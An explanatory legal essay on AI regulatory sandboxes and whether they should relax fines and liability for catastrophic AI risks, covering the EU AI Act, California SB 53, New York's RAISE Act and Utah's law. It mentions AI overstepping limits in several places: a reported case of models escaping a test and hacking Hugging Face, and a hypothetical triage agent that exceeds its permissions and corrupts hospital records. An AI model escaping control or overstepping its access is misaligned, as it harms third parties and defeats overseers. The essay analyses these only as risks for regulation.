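# Should Regulatory Sandboxes Relax Enforcement and Liability for Systemic and Catastrophic AI Risks?

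## What do regulatory sandboxes relax, and which AI risks count as systemic or catastrophic?

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision and on agreed terms. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing by Marcelin for the European Parliament's research service, traces the idea to the United Kingdom's regulation of financial technology in 2016 and mentions transport, energy, telecommunications and health among the fields that adopted it. Sandboxes for artificial intelligence are more recent. The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one. Utah and Texas have created their own, and a bill in the US Congress would add a federal one.

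In a regulatory sandbox, a company hopes to learn what the law expects before it starts selling, and the regulator hopes to see a new technology at work while few people are using it. To encourage companies to enter, many sandboxes also offer some relief from penalties or rules. This arrangement is fairly easy to defend when the worst outcome is a few dozen badly served customers, but it is much less clearly justified when the harm could be enormous, permanent, or fall on people who never joined the trial.

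### A trial with 500 users

A hypothetical company makes a phone app that assesses photographs of moles and tells users whether to see a dermatologist. The law in its country requires a licensed doctor to sign every such assessment. The app answers in seconds without a doctor's signature, so the company cannot lawfully offer it.

The company applies to the health regulator's sandbox and agrees on a plan with the regulator. The trial will run for six months in one city with no more than 500 adult volunteers, each of whom reads and signs an explanation of what the app is and how it might fail. A dermatologist will look at every photograph within two days of the app's answer. The company must report each missed cancer within 24 hours, and the regulator can stop the trial at any time. At the end, the regulator writes up the results, and the company must follow the ordinary rules again.

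The AI Act's sandboxes have much the same features. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a "controlled framework" in which a company develops, trains and tests an innovative system for a limited time, following a plan agreed with the authority. If the test involves real people in real conditions, a further document sets the place, population and duration. The EU AI Act's *Article 57* lets the authority suspend a test if a significant risk cannot be effectively mitigated, and requires it to give the company an exit report. Most of these sandboxes do not exist yet, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved the deadline for opening them from August 2026 to August 2027.

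The mole trial limits harm mainly by capping the number of users. If ten of the 500 volunteers have a melanoma, the app can miss ten at most, and the dermatologist should catch most of those within two days. People outside the trial face no risk. But the cap works only because any harm would fall on users. It may not limit the harm from a product that can hurt other people, because a single user may be enough to cause it.

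### Six kinds of relief

The mildest thing the regulator can offer is guidance, which means explaining how it interprets the signature rule and answering the company's questions. The company still faces the same penalties and possible lawsuits.

A cure period goes a little further by giving the company time to correct a breach before the regulator can impose a penalty. If the company forgets to report a missed cancer, it has, say, thirty days to fix its reporting, and pays no penalty if it does.

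The regulator can also promise to reduce or forgo a fine, usually on condition that the company follows the plan. The AI Act includes such a promise for participants who follow their plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. Cure periods and forgone fines are both forms of enforcement relief, in which a public authority promises to reduce, delay or forgo penalties for breaking a rule while the rule still binds the company.

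A rule waiver changes the rule, so for six months the company may act as if the signature requirement did not apply to it. The company pays no fine whether the regulator waives the rule or only forgoes the fine, but the difference may matter a good deal to an injured user. In many legal systems, a claimant can cite a broken safety rule as evidence of carelessness. The claimant can still do this after a forgone fine, but a waiver may remove the argument because the company broke no rule that applied to it at the time.

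The mole trial could not start on guidance or a cure period alone. The app breaks the signature rule by design every time it is used, so the company needs either a waiver or a firm promise about fines. A company that is unsure what the law requires needs far less from a sandbox than one whose product is plainly unlawful.

The last two kinds are liability relief, which limits or removes injured people's right to claim compensation. With a cap on damages, a volunteer whose cancer the app missed could recover up to a fixed sum, perhaps $100,000, and would bear any loss above that. With full immunity, the volunteer could recover nothing. When the state waives a fine, it gives up money owed to itself, but liability relief restricts a claim that belongs to the injured person. Existing AI sandboxes mostly don't remove that claim, though lawmakers have considered limiting liability outside sandboxes.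 Illinois's SB 3444, for example, is a bill to limit AI developers' liability for certain disasters.

### Fines before harm, damages after it

Suppose the company quietly stops paying the dermatologist in the second month and, by luck, the app misses nothing in the following weeks. The regulator can act at once because the company has broken the plan, but the volunteers can't claim damages because none of them has been harmed.

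Suppose the app labels a melanoma harmless and the user starts treatment four months late. The user can sue for damages but must prove an injury, a link between the injury and the app, and either carelessness by the company or a defect in the product, depending on the country and the type of claim. Any damages would go to the user, whereas a fine for the same conduct would go to the treasury.

Public enforcement can punish a breach before anyone is hurt, while private liability mainly compensates people afterwards. Courts can sometimes order a dangerous activity to stop before it injures anyone, but only if somebody knows about the danger and brings a case. Fear of being sued also makes companies take care in advance, which is a large part of the argument for leaving liability in place. A regulator that has promised not to fine a company can still shut down its test, as the AI Act's sandbox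 rules allow.

California can enforce its law on the most advanced AI models even when no one has been harmed. Under section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. New York has a similar system, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the state's current law, creates no private right to sue over a violation but preserves rights and remedies under existing law. A person injured by a model would therefore sue under the ordinary law of negligence or product liability.

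These penalties are small compared with the disasters the laws are meant to prevent. Both states apply them to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a regulator waived such a fine, the public would lose more than the company gained, because the fine enforces the duty to report.

In the European Union, private liability for AI rests largely on national law and the revised Product Liability Directive. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to harmonise part of the national rules, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that the Commission withdrew it in 2025 and has not proposed a replacement. When the AI Act leaves sandbox participants liable, what they are liable for can therefore vary by country.

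### What the statutes count as systemic or catastrophic

In finance, "systemic risk" means a risk to the financial system as a whole, such as a chain of bank failures. The AI Act defines the term differently.

Under the EU AI Act, systemic risks come from general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The risk must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which in practice means from a model into the products built on it.

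The July 2026 amendment did not change this definition. It specifies no number of deaths or sum of money, and "most advanced" refers to different models each year. The definition is also hard to apply to the Act's own sandboxes, because they admit AI systems, meaning finished or nearly finished products, while the Act attributes systemic risk to the models those systems run on. Systemic risk can therefore arise in a sandbox when a company brings in a system that runs on one of the most capable models. Even then, whether the model is covered could be disputed, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a sandbox is for products that have not yet reached it.

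The American states chose numbers. The California statute is SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI legislation, has the full text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury of more than 50 people
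- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. To meet the test, the harm must be large enough and the model must have done one of three things. It must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The statute excludes, among other things, information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere.

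New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition as California's SB 53. Older commentary often gives a different one because the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, explains that an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced this with California's wording. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's threshold also changed during drafting. A committee analysis from the California Assembly describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that set it at more than 100 people. The current figure of 50 is a drafting choice and doesn't reflect a natural dividing line between accidents.

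The list of conduct may matter more than the number. If an arithmetic error in a hospital dosing tool killed sixty patients over a year, most people would call it a catastrophe. It would not count as a catastrophic risk that materialised under either state's law, though, because the tool did nothing on the list. And although more than fifty people died, their deaths were arguably sixty separate incidents.

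Both states use the threshold to determine what a developer must assess, publish and report, not to forbid anything. New York's original act banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Cooley notes that the amendment removed the ban. Deciding who may enter a sandbox, or what relief they get there, would be a new use for these definitions.

### Scale, irreversibility and harm to third parties

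All these definitions are mainly about scale. People often conflate scale with two other properties of a harm. One is irreversibility, which depends on whether anyone can undo the harm or compensate for it. The other is whether the harm falls on a third party, someone who is neither the company nor a user of the tested product and has not agreed to the trial. People probably conflate the three because they often occur together, as they would in an epidemic that someone started using an AI model, but a harm can easily have one of these properties without the others.

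An error can affect many people without causing severe or lasting harm. For example, a payment app could overcharge 40 million users by $30 each, a total of $1.2 billion, and refund them all the next morning.

A harm can be irreversible but small in scale, as when one volunteer in the mole trial, who read the warnings and signed the form, dies of a melanoma that the app classified as harmless.

Harm to a third party can also be small and short-lived. For example, a delivery robot on a supervised test run might knock the mirror off a parked car whose owner had never heard of the test, causing $300 in damage.

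The law covers irreversibility and consent unevenly. Article 3 of the AI Act mentions irreversibility once, in its definition of a "serious incident", which includes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Its definition of systemic risk does not mention it. The Act defines informed consent only for participants in real-world testing. California's threshold counts injured people equally whether or not they volunteered.

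Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models for other developers. A limit on the number of users would not have protected Hugging Face. Autonomous cyberattacks are on SB 53's list of conduct that can create catastrophic risk, but an intrusion like this one meets the catastrophic threshold only if it also injures more than fifty people or destroys more than a billion dollars of property. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, lists unauthorised access to outside databases among the risks that were hypothetical a year earlier but have since been documented. Ziosi expects such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

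Each of the three properties weakens a different part of the usual arrangement. A very large harm may exceed what the company can pay. Compensation does little for someone who has died. Third parties never had the chance to refuse the risk. The table pairs the six kinds of relief with the three properties and gives the main problem in each case.

| Relief | Very large harm | Irreversible harm | Harm to a third party |
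|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | Fines and claims remain, but the company may be unable to pay | Fines can still come before the harm | Outsiders keep every claim |
| Cure period | Harm can spread before the deadline | The correction may come too late | An outsider may be hurt while the clock runs |
| Reduced or forgone fines | Damages remain, up to what the company owns | The main financial penalty available before harm shrinks or disappears | Outsiders can sue if they can trace the harm to the trial |
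| Rule waiver | A safeguard is missing for everyone within reach | The safeguard is missing when it was most needed | Outsiders lose a protection they never gave up |
| Cap on damages | Victims carry losses above the cap | A lifelong injury may cost more than the cap | Outsiders carry the excess without having agreed to it |
| Full immunity | Victims or taxpayers carry the whole loss | Nobody owes compensation for a permanent loss | Outsiders carry all of a risk they did not choose |

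## What does the EU AI Act spare sandbox participants, and what do they still owe?

Participants in the EU AI Act's sandboxes receive guidance and a conditional promise that authorities will not fine them. The Act does not exempt them from any rule or limit injured people's claims against them. Sandboxes in other fields can offer more. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) describes common principles, announced on 4 December, under which member states accept that a sandbox may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements.

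Most of the law on AI sandboxes is in Article 57 of the Act, which the European Parliament and Council amended through Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. On 10 November 2026 the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, which is meant to make the sandboxes work the same way in every country. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces that regulation's recitals (its introductory explanations). Any company the Act covers may apply, and small companies get priority and usually pay nothing. A product that leaves a sandbox is not thereby approved for sale or presumed to comply with the Act.

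### The three sentences of Article 57(12)

Article 57(12), reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, sets the rules on damages and fines. The paragraph's first sentence keeps providers and prospective providers liable under EU and national law for "any damage inflicted on third parties as a result of the experimentation". This creates no new claim, so an injured person must still find a liability rule that fits the case, and the company can use every defence that rule allows.

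The Act does not define "third parties". The phrase most naturally covers everyone except the company and the regulator, including trial volunteers and bystanders. If a court read it more narrowly, volunteers could probably still sue, because Article 57 does not take away their claims under ordinary law. Article 57 does not require sandbox participants to carry insurance or to show that they could pay a large award. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the rules adopted in November 2026, would have made companies with no office in the EU appoint a representative there who is liable for their participation.

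Under the second sentence, the authorities may not fine a company for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan, complies with the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The authorities have no discretion about this, so a company could presumably rely on the exemption in court.

Suppose the maker of the mole app follows the regulator's advice on how to word its warnings, and the advice turns out to be wrong. The authorities cannot fine the company for the bad warnings. But if the company reports a missed cancer after 30 hours when the plan allows 24, it has not observed the plan, and Article 57(12) has no exception for small lapses. A court might well find it disproportionate to remove the whole exemption from fines for a six-hour delay, but the company could not be sure of that when it signed.

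A participant may also be unsure which terms it has to observe, and breaking one can lose it its protection from fines. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, asked the Commission to clarify the difference between three overlapping expressions in its draft (EDPS, 2026): terms and conditions that participants accept by electronic signature, "general terms and conditions" in one of the articles, and "participation conditions and parameters" in the sandbox plan.

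Sandbox participants are exempt only from administrative fines. The authority can still order the company to correct a fault or stop the test, and prosecutors can still bring criminal charges under national law. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If it runs the sandbox, an amendment by the European Parliament and Council also lets it impose periodic penalty payments on companies that resist an investigation or ignore an order. These can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day. The amendment lists them separately from fines, so the exemption probably does not cover them.

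The third sentence of Article 57(12) waives fines under other laws, such as data protection or medical device rules, only if the authority responsible for that law was "actively involved" in supervising the system and gave guidance on how to comply. If the mole trial involves the health regulator but no data protection authority, the company can still receive a privacy fine for mishandling photographs. The Commission's draft added that participants must still comply with any EU law not supervised in the sandbox.

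This sentence could be worth more to a company than the exemption from the AI Act's fines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies from the first photograph the company collects, and its fines reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 57 also requires the sandbox to associate data protection authorities with any project that processes personal data, so their involvement should be common. It is unclear whether being "associated" amounts to being "actively involved".

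The third sentence is also drafted more loosely than the second, omitting the good-faith condition and any mention of the plan. Read literally, it would spare a company the fine even if the company ignored the guidance it received from a privacy authority. A court would probably reject this reading because it would let the company benefit from guidance it had disregarded. To prevent a related misunderstanding, the EDPS asked the Commission to state in a recital that companies still need a valid legal basis for using personal data in a sandbox. The adopted recitals contain no such statement, but the GDPR requires a legal basis anyway.

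### Companies that already have a product on sale

The first sentence of Article 57(12) applies to "providers and prospective providers", but the fine exemption mentions only "prospective providers". Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Many of the companies most likely to test powerful systems are already providers of some AI system or model.

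Suppose a company has sold a chatbot for two years and wants to use a sandbox to test a version that can operate the user's computer. Read literally, Article 57 would not protect the company from fines, because it is already a provider, but would protect a start-up testing the same thing. Parliament and the Council may have intended this because they thought an established company knows the rules and needs less help. The omission of existing providers could also be a drafting mistake, since Article 57 refers to "providers or prospective providers" almost everywhere else, including where it describes who agrees the sandbox plan. The July 2026 amendment rewrote several paragraphs of the article but did not change this one.

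A more plausible reading is that the company's status depends on the product, so the chatbot company is a prospective provider of the new version and still a provider of the old one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 139* places sandboxes in the "development and pre-marketing phase", and the Commission's draft would have admitted a system already on sale only if the company was going to modify it substantially. On this reading, the authorities could fine the company for a fault in the version on sale, such as a missing safeguard, but not for the same fault in the sandbox version.

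The same approach works when the model is the product already on sale. If a company released a general-purpose model last year and now wants to test a new medical assistant built on it, the company would be a prospective provider of the assistant and a provider of the model. The sandbox would not affect fines for how it released the model. No court has ruled on any of this. A cautious company would ask the authority to write its status into the plan, although the authority's opinion would not bind the Court of Justice.

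### How large are the forgone fines?

Article 99 of the Act sets three levels of fine. Using a prohibited AI practice, such as certain kinds of social scoring, can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A provider that breaches its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3%. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%.

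The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. The July 2026 amendment extended the lower figure to small mid-caps (companies that have outgrown the small-business category), but only for the second and third levels. The table applies these rules to three hypothetical companies.

| Type of infringement | Small company, turnover €20 million | Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million | Large company, turnover €50 billion |
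|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €1.4 million | €35 million | €3.5 billion |
| Breach of a high-risk provider's duties | €600,000 | €3 million | €1.5 billion |
| Misleading information | €200,000 | €1 million | €500 million |

These are maximums, and authorities must set the actual fine in proportion to the case. But the same exemption spares the large company up to 2,500 times as much as the small one. Waiving the small company's fine changes little, because the threat of that fine does very little to protect the public. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the fine may be the only financial penalty large enough to influence a decision before anyone is hurt.

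Sandbox participants may face few fines anyway, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a product reaches the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. But under the Act's definition, a properly run real-world test does not count as putting the system on the market or into service. The exemption from fines therefore matters mostly in borderline cases. For example, a hospital might come to rely on a test system for everyday decisions, and an authority might later argue that the company had put it into service without meeting the Act's requirements.

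The exemption is even narrower for now because the amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A company that enters a national sandbox in August 2027, when the sandboxes are due to open, could finish a three-month trial before any of these duties apply to anyone.

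### The power to stop a test

Article 57(11) leaves the authorities' ordinary supervisory powers intact and requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If mitigation is impossible, the authority can suspend the test or the company's whole participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office when it does.

This power to end a trial probably protects outsiders better than a fine would, since the authority can use it the day someone notices a danger. But the authority must first conclude that mitigation would not work, and a company can delay that conclusion by proposing one fix after another. Under the article, authorities must also use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI", which gives a hesitant official a reason to wait.

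The Commission's draft would have made it easier to stop a test by letting the authority treat mitigation as impossible whenever the company had breached the conditions in its plan or given reasons for wanting to stop. The EDPS objected that the draft used "suspension" and "termination" inconsistently, and asked the Commission to make clear that authorities must tell the AI Office about temporary suspensions too. If authorities reported only permanent suspensions, the AI Office would miss a pattern of brief ones across several countries, which might be the first sign of a problem in a model that many companies use.

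An order to stop works on a triage tool in one hospital because the hospital can switch the tool off. But it does little about stolen copies of a model, or files that an AI agent has already overwritten on another company's servers. The Act's separate conditions on consent and reversibility for real-world tests deal with part of this problem.

These sandboxes do not yet cover some of the most physically dangerous products. For cars, aircraft and, since the July amendment, machinery, Article 57 applies only once the EU has written the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into the laws for those products.

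### Does the exemption reach the most capable models?

The companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce what the Act defines as systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Only the Commission enforces these duties, and under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

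The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026. Its rules for doing so, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August 2026 and cover access to models, the choice of independent experts and the steps that lead to a fine. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October, and in November Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A sandbox that could shield a company from Article 101 would now be very valuable to that company.

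The exemption in Article 57(12) could be read to cover breaches of Article 55, because it applies to "infringements of this Regulation" and Article 55 is part of that regulation. The July amendment strengthened this reading by adding Article 57(3a), which lets the AI Office open its own sandbox. That sandbox is for systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A new chatbot from a leading AI developer would be a typical candidate, though small companies and small mid-caps get priority. The AI Office would be giving guidance on the chatbot while supervising the model inside it.

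Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that Article 57(12) does not protect model providers from fines under Article 101. Article 57(3a), like the Act's definition of a sandbox, refers only to AI systems. Article 57(12) removes "administrative fines", the term used in Article 99, whereas Article 101 uses only "fines" for the penalties the Commission may impose on model providers. Article 57(12) also refers to fines imposed by "the authorities". Because the chapter is about national regulators, this probably means those regulators, and the AI Office when it acts as one in its own sandbox. It would also be odd for a paragraph about supervised product tests to suspend the main penalty for systemic risk without mentioning models.

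The narrower reading is more convincing, so a developer should assume that joining a sandbox does not protect it from fines under Article 101. But the texts may still allow some protection. The Commission's draft required each plan to list the obligations under the Act that participation covers, so a developer could ask the AI Office to list Article 55 and advise on how to meet it. If the office agreed and the developer followed the advice, a later fine for the same conduct would be hard to defend, whatever Article 57(12) means, because a general principle of EU law protects legitimate expectations. This protection would come from the office's specific assurances and would cover only what it had advised on.

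A sandbox participant's obligations also depend on when the duties under Article 55 begin. If the Act's exclusion for models still in research, development or prototyping applies, the developer has no such duties and needs no exemption. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run, which suggests that the Commission expects developers to manage systemic risk well before release. A participant could therefore face no ordinary fines for testing an unreleased chatbot, while the Commission holds the participant responsible for the unreleased model underlying it.

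The AI Office's sandbox doesn't cover everything either. The amendment keeps AI for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, under national supervision even when one company developed both the model and the system. A leading developer that wanted to test a power grid controller would have to enter a national sandbox, whose staff may never have evaluated such a model.

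### What an injured person can claim

Liability "under applicable Union and national liability law" depends on who is hurt and what they lose. The main EU law is the Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which covers software, including AI systems, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software is a product.

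Product liability is strict, so the claimant does not have to show that the company was careless. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
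- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work

Only individuals can claim, not companies. They can recover financial losses that result from covered damage, such as wages lost after an injury, but not purely financial losses. The 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items at no less than €70 million, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive removes that option. It also stops companies from excluding their liability by contract, so a waiver in the volunteers' consent forms would not remove these claims.

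The directive helps claimants prove a defect in an AI system, which can be very difficult. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible. It must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

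If a sandbox participant breaks a safety rule, a claimant can still use the breach to invoke the presumption, even when the authorities forgo the fine. But if the rule applies only once a product reaches the market, a company testing before then has not broken it. Testing early therefore spares the company the fine and can also deprive the victim of the presumption.

The company has a more serious defence in Article 11 of the directive, which exempts a manufacturer that did not place the product on the market or put it into service. AI sandboxes exist for products that have not yet reached either step. The company would add that, under the AI Act, a properly run real-world test does not count as placing a product on the market or putting it into service.

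The claimant can reasonably reply that the AI Act's statement about real-world tests holds only "within the meaning of" that Act, and that the Product Liability Directive has its own definition of putting into service. Under the Directive, it means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, when nobody has placed it on the market before. A supervised trial in a working hospital seems to fit this definition, but a purely internal test, in which the product escapes from the company's own laboratory, fits much less well.

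Older case law points both ways. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish county's hospital service made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and a defective batch ruined a kidney that a man was about to receive from his brother. The county had never sold the fluid, but the EU Court of Justice held that using it in treatment put it into circulation, which was the equivalent test in the 1985 directive. In *O'Byrne* (2006), a vaccine case, the same court said a product is put into circulation when it leaves the production process and enters a marketing process. A trial patient is closer to the man in *Veedfald*. A bystander harmed by an escaped prototype would have a harder case, despite never having agreed to take part.

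A company can also argue that nobody could have known about the defect. The test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, including while the product remained under the manufacturer's control, so the ignorance of the company's own staff is not enough. The sandbox may weaken this defence. If the plan lists "agent exceeds its permissions" among the risks to monitor, the company can hardly claim that this failure was undiscoverable. The defence would be more plausible for unforeseen kinds of failure, which are a large part of the worry with new AI systems. Countries that already exclude this defence may continue to do so, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely under the old directive.

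Losses outside the directive fall under national law, where the claimant usually has to prove fault. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped these claimants by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. Each country would still have decided which kinds of loss to compensate.

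### An accident in three countries

A hypothetical Belgian company with €20 million in annual turnover enters the Belgian sandbox in October 2028. Its AI agent ranks emergency patients by urgency and updates their records, which is a high-risk use under the Act. One hospital takes part. The agent runs on a general-purpose model that a large American developer already sells in the EU.

One night the agent tries to repair a damaged record and gains access to the storage company that hosts the hospital's files. It overwrites data belonging to thousands of other customers in Belgium, France and Germany. Forty people die and hundreds are injured because hospitals outside the trial treat them from corrupted records. Households lose private files, businesses lose data, and companies that depend on those businesses have to close for days. The total loss is €1 billion.

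The Belgian authority suspends the test within hours, which prevents further damage but does not reverse the loss. If the company kept to its plan and followed the guidance, the authority cannot fine it under the AI Act. That fine would have been at most €600,000, or 0.06% of the loss. If the company had given the agent wider access than the plan allowed, it would lose the exemption, and the authority could fine it up to that amount.

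It is less clear what France and Germany can do. Article 57(12) does not say whether "the authorities" are only those of the country that runs the sandbox or all those in the EU. The wider reading is likely for the AI Act's own fines, because an exemption that ended at the border would be of little use in a single market. The exemption covers data protection fines only if the responsible authority took part in the sandbox. The Belgian privacy regulator may have done so, but its French and German counterparts did not. In cross-border cases, the GDPR normally gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main base. This might protect the company in practice, but the legal question would remain open.

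The American developer is not a sandbox participant, so it gets no exemption. If it failed to assess the risk that its model would break into other companies' systems, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million, which would go to the EU budget and not to the victims.

Victims could sue the Belgian company in Belgium or in the country where they suffered the damage. The EU's special rule for choosing the law in product cases fits poorly here because the product was not on sale anywhere. Courts would probably apply the general rule instead, which selects the law of the place where the damage occurred. The table divides the loss by the kind of claim available.

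| Loss | Amount | Product Liability Directive | French fault law | German fault law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | €150 million | Covered | Covered if fault is proved | Covered if fault is proved |
| Private files and property | €50 million | Covered | Covered if fault is proved | Property covered; hosted files doubtful |
| Data of hospitals and businesses | €300 million | Not covered | Covered if fault is proved | Doubtful for hosted files |
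| Lost trade of businesses whose own data survived | €500 million | Not covered | Possible if the loss is direct and certain | Usually not covered |

The Product Liability Directive therefore applies to at most €200 million, a fifth of the total, and only if the court rejects the defence that the product was not yet on the market. If the defence succeeds, even the families of the dead must prove that the company was at fault.

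Proving fault may be hard when the company has followed its sandbox plan. The families might argue that no careful company would let an experimental agent change records without a human check. The company would answer that a public authority had reviewed and approved the plan. That approval does not automatically excuse the company, because it concerns the AI Act and a court can demand more care than a regulator did, but it is good evidence of reasonable conduct. Following the plan therefore spares the company the fine and also weakens the fault claims against it, even though Article 57(12) does not formally limit those claims.

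A business is more likely to be compensated for purely financial loss in France than in Germany. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, and does not exclude purely financial loss. German law mainly protects listed interests such as life, health and property. Germany's highest civil court once awarded compensation to a poultry farmer whose incubator eggs died when someone cut the power line, because the eggs were property, but it has refused compensation to factories that lost only production. German courts have also treated deleted files as damage to the disk that held them, but it is unclear whether this helps a business whose files were on a storage company's disks.

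Lawyers would turn to the American developer, because the case against the Belgian company is so uncertain and the company probably couldn't pay €200 million anyway. The developer's model is on sale, so it cannot use the defence for unmarketed products. Under the directive, the maker of a defective component and the maker of the whole product are each liable to the victim for the full amount. But the claimants would have to show that the model itself was defective. The developer would reply that the model did what a capable agent does when somebody gives it the wrong permissions, and that the fault was in the Belgian company's design. The directive exempts a component maker if the defect is due to the design of the whole product.

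The sandbox's records could help settle the question. The Commission's draft required the exit report to list serious incidents, and an earlier, smaller attempt by the agent to enter another system would be strong evidence. However, under Article 57, the authority may publish the exit report only if the company agrees. A claimant can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, but must first know enough to make the claim plausible. A family in Aachen whose relative died after a hospital read the wrong record would have to trace the error through a storage company to a sandbox trial in another country that nobody had told them about.

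## What does a Utah mitigation agreement waive?

Utah can let a company do something state law forbids, while Article 57 of the EU AI Act keeps every rule in force and removes only fines. Utah has so far used this power mainly for narrow health products. Its best-documented agreement lets software renew prescriptions, which otherwise requires a licensed professional. Under that agreement, anyone the software injures can still sue.

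### The statute and its five tests

The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), chapter 13-72, created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce. A company in any industry can ask the office for a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract between the company, the office and the agency that regulates the company's field. The agreement permits the company to use an AI product despite a state law or rule that might otherwise restrict that use. It must also include at least one of a cure period, reduced civil fines during the test, or other terms such as safeguards and reports.

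To qualify, a company must show the office that:

1. it has the technical expertise to develop the technology and use it, or supervise its use, responsibly
2. it has enough money to meet its obligations during testing
3. the technology has potentially substantial benefits for consumers, which may outweigh the identified risks of relaxing enforcement
4. it has an effective plan to monitor and minimise the identified risks of testing
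5. risk assessments support the proposed limits on the test's scale, scope and duration

The office must audit participants regularly and can end an agreement at any time, for any reason. It can immediately remove a company that breaks the law or the agreement, and that company then faces the usual civil and criminal penalties. The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office can grant two 12-month extensions, so a test can run for up to three years. The state accepts no responsibility for losses that a participant causes, so victims of a bankrupt company cannot recover their losses from Utah.

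Any legal requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies. The statute does not limit an agreement to one rule, and the prescription agreement relaxes several, although the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, a page for the public, describes an agreement as adjusting how "one specific rule" applies.

### What changed in May 2026

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), known as HB 320, rewrote much of the chapter, effective 6 May 2026. It left the five tests almost unchanged. The table shows the most relevant differences.

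| Subject | 2024 law | Since 6 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible test | Two years | Three years |
| Public bodies that can sign, besides the office | State agencies | Also courts, public schools and universities, and local governments |
| Clarifying a rule without waiving it | No separate procedure | A "joint interpretation agreement" |
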